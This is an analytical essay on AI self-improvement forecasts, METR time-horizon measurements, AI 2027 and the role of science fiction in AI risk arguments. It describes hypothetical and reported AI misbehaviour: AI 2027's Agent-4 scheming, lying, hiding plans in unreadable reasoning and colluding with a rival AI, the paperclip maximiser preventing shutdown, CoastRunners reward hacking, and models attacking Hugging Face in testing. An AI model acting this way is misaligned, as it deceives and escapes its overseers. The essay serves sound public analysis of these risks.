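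The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If experiments matter more than labour, either AI must already be making researchers far more than ten times as productive, which is hard to believe, or less of the acceleration comes from AI than METR thinks. Kwa (2026), also of METR, made a similar calculation from different data. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, but every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of AI-written code is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025, which people who have reviewed AI-written code may question. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

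### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the headline number, which was that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development.

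"Led" refers to level 4 on Anthropic's automation scale, which runs from 0, for work without any AI, to 5, for work that AI does with no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level. The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

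A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, even if Claude overstated the share of work done by Claude models. But r depends on how much faster the work gets done, which that share doesn't measure. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Claude does help with the rest, so the gain could be much larger, but nobody could calculate it from the share. The level of supervision may matter more. As long as a person has to check every project, the supply of people limits the loop, and it can't reach the speeds in the bottom row of the table.

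Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to the part of research that Chiang thought machines lacked. It compared Claude's choice of what to try next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If AI can choose good experiments, researchers would waste less computing power on bad ones, which would loosen the limit that Cotra's calculation depends on. Matching a researcher's choice is a fairly modest standard, though, because AI would eventually have to choose better than the people who built it for the loop to accelerate.

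### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google's experience shows that the amount of code AI writes may be a poor measure of how much it speeds up AI development. The company published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. That month, Decrypt covered the findings in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", reporting that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of the lab's models' abilities kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

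Then, on 29 November, the *News International* published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a lab needs ever more research labour just to hold its pace, and AI may now supply the extra. AI would then be a major factor in progress that isn't speeding up. A steady rate on the index would fit an r of about 1, or a lower r with growing budgets. Alternatively, the lab may have changed a lot in six weeks, or an executive who sells AI may have been less careful in an interview than his colleagues were in a safety report. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure that would help decide between these explanations.

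A difference between the companies would also make sense, because they use different models and may give them different jobs. But Google's result is a problem for anyone who treats METR's figure as a general law, and a reason to take the 1.4 for all developers seriously alongside the 1.9 for Anthropic alone.

### From fast research to fast change

Even if the self-improvement loop runs fast, the last claim in Williams's summary of the narrative still needs an argument, because a brilliant model in a data centre would not yet have changed how anyone farms or builds houses. Williams notes that some believers predict unprecedented economic growth.

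"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the most careful case for slow change. It separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations rearrange their work around the products. Each stage moves at its own pace. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the factory floor so that each machine could have its own motor, and they would have needed to do this even if the motors had been better.

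AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also warn against mistaking widespread use for heavy use. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

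Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier inventions, and that professionals in cautious fields such as medicine and law used chatbots without waiting for their institutions to decide. More importantly, their scenario doesn't require hospitals and factories to adopt AI at first, because the self-improvement loop runs inside AI companies, which use their own models. By the time the rest of the world has to decide how to use AI, there is a superintelligence that can help redesign factories, and governments that fear falling behind a rival have strong reasons to let it do so.

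Anthropic's figures support the claim about AI companies. Going from almost nothing to a quarter of the research in six months is far faster than the forty years that electric motors took. But AI is easier to adopt at an AI company than anywhere else. The staff know the models better than anyone, no regulator has to approve a new training script, and a test can often show within minutes whether the code works. Electricity grids and hospitals have none of these advantages, so fast adoption at Anthropic is weak evidence of how fast they would adopt AI.

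In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. They still disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is coming soon, which depends partly on r and partly on dates. The sceptics conceded more than it seems, since the agreement means that the history of electricity is a guide only to the machines we have so far. The believers also made a concession, because on their own account AI that falls short of strong AGI will change the economy slowly.

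Slow adoption protects less against harm than against disruption. A medical AI can't cure anyone until hospitals adopt it, but the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before any customer had adopted them. A fast loop would also leave less time to check each new model before it helped build the next. Cegłowski thought it absurd to expect programmers who can't make a secure webcam to give a machine values that would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification. Graves agreed on this point and concluded that nobody should attempt it. He wanted researchers to build systems that had limited tasks and that people could correct when they went wrong.

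Anthropic's threshold for concern about speed is "dramatically accelerated" AI progress, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market launch, the company said it might reach this point imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already reached the point of dramatic acceleration.

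According to the joint statement in *Asterisk*, a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one. They would find that hard at present because the evidence that METR found most informative remains confidential. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena it.

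## Science fiction and detailed scenarios

Critics who call the superintelligence narrative science fiction may mean that its ideas came from stories, or that it persuades people the way a story does. The first complaint is partly true, but it matters less than critics suppose. Decades of psychological experiments support the second. *AI 2027* is the obvious place to apply their findings, because it is a forecast written as a story.

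### Novelists and theorists

West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) traces the industry's ideas about AI to postwar science fiction, mostly filtered through films, television and comic books. Its main example is a short story Arthur C. Clarke published in *Playboy* in the 1960s. Madi, in *Flash Crash Frankenstein and the Birth of the Web*, quotes the opening, in which every telephone in the world rings at 01:50 GMT on 1 December 1975. The telephone network has acquired so many connections that it has come to life. The journalist John Markoff, in a summary included in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, says it acts like a newborn baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The blogger complains that rich and powerful people now believe the story's premise, that any sufficiently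 complex system will become superintelligent by itself and will want above all to survive.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, included a similar premise among four routes to superhuman intelligence, suggesting that large computer networks might "wake up". But Good's argument doesn't depend on it. His machine becomes more intelligent through deliberate design, which AI companies are spending billions on. Good had also finished a first draft by April 1963, before Clarke's story came out, if SF Encyclopedia is right to date it to January 1964. Tim Berners-Lee has named the story as one of the inspirations for the World Wide Web.

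I. J. Good thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that so few people made this point outside science fiction. He also answered an objection from a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

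His ideas then went back into fiction. In 1967 he advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from Virginia Tech, where he had taught. In the novel of the same name, Clarke explains how the computer HAL can think by saying that Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had shown in the 1980s how neural networks could grow by themselves. Good later wished Clarke had said the 1990s, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*.

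In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few travellers arrive in the far future to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, perhaps by turning into something they can't understand. Seven years later he presented the same idea to a NASA symposium as a forecast. He thought science fiction writers had felt the effects of this change first, when those who tried to work out honestly what technology would do found "an opaque wall across the future" that kept getting closer. He also mentioned stories in which governments ban thinking machines, and argued that a real ban would fail because any country or company that obeyed it would lose to one that didn't.

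A novelist's difficulty imagining 2050 is weak evidence about what that year will be like. But Vinge based his predicted dates for superintelligence on the growth of computing power, which readers can check without relying on fiction. He was right that hardware would keep improving. Whether better hardware will lead to superintelligence is a technical question, and his being a novelist doesn't affect the answer.

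### The genie and the paper clips

The best-known story in the debate is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2003. Suppose a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI scores each plan only by the number of clips it expects the plan to produce. While the AI is weak, the best plan is to run the factory well. As it becomes more capable, it finds better plans, such as buying other factories, improving its own software and taking over mines. At some point the owner will have enough clips and want to switch it off, and the AI, like the program that processed invoices, will score higher if it prevents this. The AI may understand that nobody wanted this, but that makes no difference because its score doesn't include what people want.

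In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski compares this machine to a genie from folklore, which is all-powerful and grants wishes so literally that the wisher regrets them. The comparison is fair, and believers have made similar ones. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice in 1960 to warn about machines that pursue the wrong purpose too well. In most genie tales, however, the wisher could have chosen better words. Bostrom worries that people may not be able to write down everything they care about, however careful they are.

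The genie comes from folklore, but software does sometimes behave like it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It rammed other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Leaving the lagoon would not have earned it more points, so the experiment supports the part of Bostrom's story about badly chosen goals but not the part about taking over the world.

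Cegłowski also repeats the story's most memorable detail, that the machine kills people for the iron in their blood, but the argument is stronger without it. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paper clips. All of humanity would yield about 33,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in less than ten minutes. A machine that wanted iron would have little reason to get it from people. It might still get rid of them because they could switch it off, or because it wanted their land and electricity.

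### Whether Lem would help

Near the end of his talk, Cegłowski asks how to cure the industry and answers, "We need better scifi!" He recommends the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem and the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, who lived through the Second World War and then under totalitarian governments, where they had to express their ideas indirectly. He believes this taught them how people actually behave and where utopian thinking leads. He finds almost none of their humility in American or British science fiction, except in Kubrick's work. The exception is awkward because Kubrick's scientific advisers on *2001* included I. J. Good, who came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

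In his reply for MIRI, Graves quotes Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959). A character predicts that an arms race will push two rival powers to build ever larger strategy machines. If a parliament stops to debate whether to give its machine the money it demands, the other side may gain a lead, so parliaments will eventually lose the power to decide. The character expects the world to become a chessboard on which two machines play with human pieces. Graves admits that Lem may not have agreed with his character, but the passage shows that Lem had thought about the problem.

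Lem also wrote *Golem XIV*, in which a computer built for the American military becomes far more intelligent than people, loses interest in war and gives lectures instead. Cegłowski, who expected a paperclip maximiser to write poems, could cite it in his support. Lem's readers can find support for either side, so his novels probably wouldn't change the mind of anyone who had already chosen one. In *The Investigation*, frightened governments hand power to the machines, so the machines don't have to seize it. The scenarios of the joke-telling robot and the paperclip maximiser don't include this idea.

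### A story with footnotes

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a similar story with dates. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, decides to build AI that is good at AI research. In early 2026 its models speed up its work on algorithms by 50%. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2. In March its successor automates coding, and by June most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Each is better at AI research than any person, and together they make a year's progress on algorithms every week. But training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for looking honest, whether or not it is. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it is willing to scheme against the company.

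Evidence of this leaks to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it because China is only months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor persuades everyone that it is safe. It then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. The machines bring a few years of great prosperity, then kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee isolates Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives and grows rich, with a handful of people in control of the superintelligence.

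The AI 2027 website looks like a technical report. Each chapter title starts with a date, such as "Late 2025" or "February 2027", and a panel of charts changes as the reader scrolls. The models have version numbers, and AI 2027 gives the number of calculations needed to train them. It says that OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent were invented to avoid singling out any real company, but they buy chips from Nvidia and worry about Taiwan like real ones. It even includes polling figures for July 2027, when 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

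Engineers are used to trusting documents like this, because someone can check a specification that contains numbers. In the theft of Agent-2, for example, the thieves copy a model of about 3 terabytes by making each of about 25 servers leak around 4% of it, a piece of roughly 100 gigabytes. They keep the rate just under a gigabyte a second so that nobody notices a jump in traffic. A reader with a calculator can confirm that each piece would take about two minutes to transfer. But the plan also needs an insider with the right passwords, a way to extract the encryption keys and, above all, a model like Agent-2 in February 2027. The reader can't check any of these with a calculator, but may feel readier to believe them after finding the arithmetic correct.

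*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it away and did it again. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and his co-authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". The team warns that the chapters after 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones, and that progress during 2027 might be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been only their most likely single year for AGI, and that they had thought a later date more likely than not.

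AI 2027 gives several reasons for presenting its forecast as a story. It argues that most claims about the future are too vague to be wrong, while a concrete one lets people judge years later who was right. Writing out the whole sequence also helped its writers notice questions and connections they had missed. The paper compares the exercise to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. It describes its goal as accuracy, says it isn't recommending anything, and offers prizes for the best rival scenarios.

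Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI companies. *AI 2027*'s five authors have since proposed a remedy for the danger they described. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the plan in July. It recommends an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. In the plan, Thomas Larsen, one of the five, calls the present course a "really scary status quo".

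Pinker treats the story's detail as its weakness. He opens his November essay, under the heading "Really? Really?", with the passage in which the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He then points out that the year in the title is about six weeks away. The passage sounds absurd when quoted alone, but so would any sufficiently detailed account of an unprecedented event. The authors could replace the drones with something else without changing the rest of their argument. Pinker's opening gives good reason to doubt that the world will end in this particular way, but nobody has claimed to know that it will.

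### What detail does to belief

Adding details to a story should make it seem less likely, because more has to be true. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983) that people often judge the more detailed version more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

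In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate, from 0.14% to 0.47%. Some critics of the earlier experiment think that students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, but that can't explain the analysts' estimates, because none of them saw both versions.

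An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. In 300 of 1,000 possible futures, China steals a powerful AI model, and 30 of those 300 end in catastrophe because the theft sets off a reckless race. In the other 700 there is no theft, and 42 end in catastrophe for other reasons.

| | Futures | Ending in catastrophe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals a model | 300 | 30 | 10% |
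| No theft | 700 | 42 | 6% |
| All futures | 1,000 | 72 | 7.2% |

The probability of any kind of catastrophe is 7.2%. The probability that China steals a model and catastrophe follows is only 3%, or 30 in 1,000 futures. But the theft gives the reader a reason for the catastrophe, and if it happens, the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%. A reader who has just pictured the theft may answer 10% and forget that the theft probably won't happen. Readers can make the same mistake at every step of a plot, just as they can with a chain of premises.

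People judge combinations of events better when they think in counts instead of percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When the researchers asked instead how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. Readers of *AI 2027* can likewise ask in how many of 100 futures a Chinese theft, a misaligned Agent-4 and a fatal committee vote would all occur. *AI 2027* presents its story as one of many possible futures, which suggests the number would be low.

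Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, each group rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that imagining could also affect what people bought. Researchers visited householders in Arizona, told some of them about the advantages of cable television, and asked others to imagine enjoying those advantages. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

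Steven Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues (1985) found that trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. They told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who struggled to imagine the vague ones thought they were less likely to catch it than students who hadn't tried to imagine anything.

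*AI 2027* makes superintelligence easier to imagine, as the easily pictured symptoms did for the disease. Bostrom's book is abstract and often hard to picture, whereas *AI 2027* describes exhausted researchers watching a performance chart climb while their own ideas become useless. Warnings that the story is only one possibility may not do much to weaken its influence. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) found that readers who became absorbed in a story moved towards the beliefs it implied, whether the researchers had labelled it fact or fiction. However, these studies concern students, voters and television customers, and none measured how *AI 2027* affected its readers.

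### From "if" to "when"

Newport's account of what happened after ChatGPT fits these experiments. He thinks the rationalists had spent so long writing about what a rogue AI would do that, once anything seemed possible, they "couldn't help but latch onto" the belief that one was coming. On this view, two decades of "what if" stories had the same effect as Carroll's request to imagine a Carter victory.

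But the timing counts against the simplest form of this explanation. The rationalists had imagined superintelligence in detail since the early 2000s, and Newport himself says that they treated it as a hypothetical until ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that it took a machine that could hold a conversation, and not imagination alone, to change their view. Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed at about the same time without having spent twenty years on the rationalists' stories. Long practice may still have affected how rationalists interpreted ChatGPT, since people who have imagined an outcome for years readily see signs of it. That would help them notice a real danger quickly, but it would also make them more likely to see one that isn't there.

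The safety researcher who answered Newport in the comments also objected to demanding proof before talking about superintelligence. The researcher argued that governments plan for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within twenty years, and sensible people move a heater away from the curtains, though nobody can prove that the invasion or the fire will happen. The researcher put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at around 50%. Another reader replied that people in the 2010s had expected self-driving cars to take over by the 2020s, and that fusion reactors are always said to be fifteen years away. Both were arguing about whether superintelligence will arrive, and neither relied on a detailed scenario.

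### What stories are good for

Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence long before most of his critics took an interest in him. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he complained that whenever he tried to discuss advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A writer makes up every event in a film and chooses those that will hold an audience, so the events aren't a sample of what really happens. Stories also can't express uncertainty. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky wrote an unreadable scene in which a hero carries a weapon into an alien spaceship, and the weapon has one probability of being a titanium sword and another of being an iron crowbar.

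Yudkowsky's warning applies to his own side as much as to Hollywood. A reader who becomes more afraid of AI because Agent-4 deceived OpenBrain has learned nothing about AI from the deception, since the scenario's writers decided that it would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares also devote the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI named Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. They don't offer its details as a prediction, but the experiments suggest that readers will remember them anyway.

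Fiction misleads sceptics too. Graves points out that wars between people and machines in films are usually close, because an even fight makes better drama. Someone who grew up on these films may expect humanity to have a fair chance of winning. Newport summarises the self-improvement argument as one AI building a smarter one "until suddenly we have Skynet", the murderous computer network in *The Terminator*. The name makes the argument sound silly without showing what is wrong with it. In *AI 2027*, officials underestimate the pace of progress in May 2027 partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. This is clever but slightly unfair, because a reader's disbelief then counts as something the scenario predicted.

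Some ideas from science fiction turn out to be true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, worked out the following year how a nuclear chain reaction might work, and kept his patent secret because Wells had shown him what it could lead to. Wells anticipated the weapon but got the details wrong. His bombs went on exploding for weeks, and airmen dropped them by hand from open aeroplanes. A reader could have correctly judged these details implausible and still been wrong to dismiss the bomb. But many more writers described inventions that never appeared, so Szilard's example shows only that an idea shouldn't be dismissed because a novelist had it first.

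Detailed scenarios can also correct people's tendency to overlook possibilities they haven't been shown. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several common causes from the diagram, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but people put it at 14%. Someone who can't think of any way for AI to cause a catastrophe may likewise rate the danger too low, and a story that describes one gives them a good reason to raise their estimate. But a single vivid scenario can also lead them to overlook all the others, including the many in which nothing terrible happens.

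*AI 2027* lets readers choose between a race ending, in which humanity goes extinct, and a slowdown ending, in which it survives, but superintelligence arrives in both within about a year of the split. Having two endings may make a reader less certain of doom, but it doesn't challenge the assumption that everything will happen fast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path and says that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

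However, critics can dispute a detailed scenario more precisely than a mood. The same review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, objects to making OpenBrain the clear leader, with every competitor at least three months behind. The reviewer calls this "very wrong" because the real companies are close together, and expects them to stay close as researchers change jobs and take ideas with them. If so, one company's committee couldn't decide the fate of the world by voting to slow down, because the other companies would carry on. Critics couldn't have made this objection to Good's paper because it mentions no companies.

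In AI 2027, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English in March 2027 and begin to think in long lists of numbers that people can't read, which makes it much easier for Agent-4 to hide its plans. The scenario acknowledges that, as far as its writers knew, no leading company had yet done this with its best models. It says that if the first AI to automate AI research still thinks in mostly honest English, that AI's faults will be much easier to notice and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic".

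## Trend lines, forecasts and how they have turned out

*AI 2027* dates the events in its story, and its forecasters based those dates partly on a chart that the non-profit METR published in March 2025. The chart plots the length of the software tasks each leading AI model can complete against the model's release date. GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly two hours. The models in between fall close to a straight line.

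### Why a straight line persuades

The line is straight because task length has doubled at regular intervals and the vertical axis is logarithmic, with each step up multiplying the length by the same amount. On an ordinary axis, the early models would all lie flat along the bottom. Readers can extend a straight line with a ruler, without a definition of intelligence or a theory of how AI works, so they can skip most of the arguments about ladders and cats.

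Engineers have seen forecasts based on trend lines work. For decades chip companies planned products around processors not yet designed, because the number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling, and the plans mostly succeeded. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention that the *New York Times* has compared METR's trend line to that one, and an AI safety researcher has compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They point out that instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, whereas METR's figures are statistical estimates that depend on which tasks it chose. A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. On a chart that runs from two seconds to two hours, a model plotted at twice its true value would still appear close to the line.

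### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, averaged the successful attempts, and had each model try every task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

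chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours and an 80% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The curve then gives it a 20% chance on a 50-hour task, because two hours is a fifth of the horizon and 50 hours is five times the horizon.

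The horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon, which is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work, was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Requiring more reliability therefore delayed each milestone but barely changed the growth rate.

### What the measurement leaves out

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work on its own, as many people think. The AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third,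 and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were also new to the projects. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained METR's own code to fix the same problems. A two-hour task on the chart is therefore closer to what a freelancer can do in two hours on the first day than to what an experienced employee can do in that time.

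The biggest omission is work that a computer can't score. METR's tasks had clear instructions and automatic marking, and most jobs have neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works, though none was as messy as running a department. The results only partly support the critics. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

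In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and added harder cases. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. That is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, as with choosing a new research direction. This matters for the self-improvement argument because AI would have to take over such choices as part of the job.

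The test is also nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model passed most of the tasks and METR had few longer ones.

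Hours may not be a good unit of difficulty either. The newsletter Understanding AI divided three hours by two seconds to calculate that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. But when the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal distances on the chart represent equal progress, though they don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

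### From an hour to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 7.4 times to get from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks. Fitting the trend line to all the models since 2019 gives a doubling time of seven months, so this would take 52 months. Fitting it only to the models since 2024 gives a doubling time of four months, which shortens the forecast to 30 months, a difference of almost two years.

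Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the horizons in January with more tasks, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that the trend since 2024 had become much steeper than the old one, which multiplied the horizon by 3.3 each year. In November, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at that rate models would reach it in mid-2027, a year before the early end of the original range.

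Cotra had tried to allow for faster progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Her upper figure of 40 hours has turned out to be about right.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks we can learn little about real work from these numbers. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than people who knew the code, so part of the gap is unsurprising if the companies measured tasks by the time their own employees need.

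A 33-fold gap is also smaller than it sounds, because it amounts to about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current rate. If real work always lagged the benchmark by that factor, every milestone would arrive a year and a half late. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, METR's slope is too steep for real work, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

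### Whether the curve will flatten

Critics often reply to a chart like METR's that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, as when bacteria in a dish double until they run out of food. This is true, but the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about where it will level off. If two quantities start at 1 and at first double every year, but one levels off at a thousand and the other at a million, then after five years the first has reached 31 and the second 32. An estimate as rough as "5.3 to 66 hours" is too imprecise to distinguish them. METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data, in which it had seen no slowdown.

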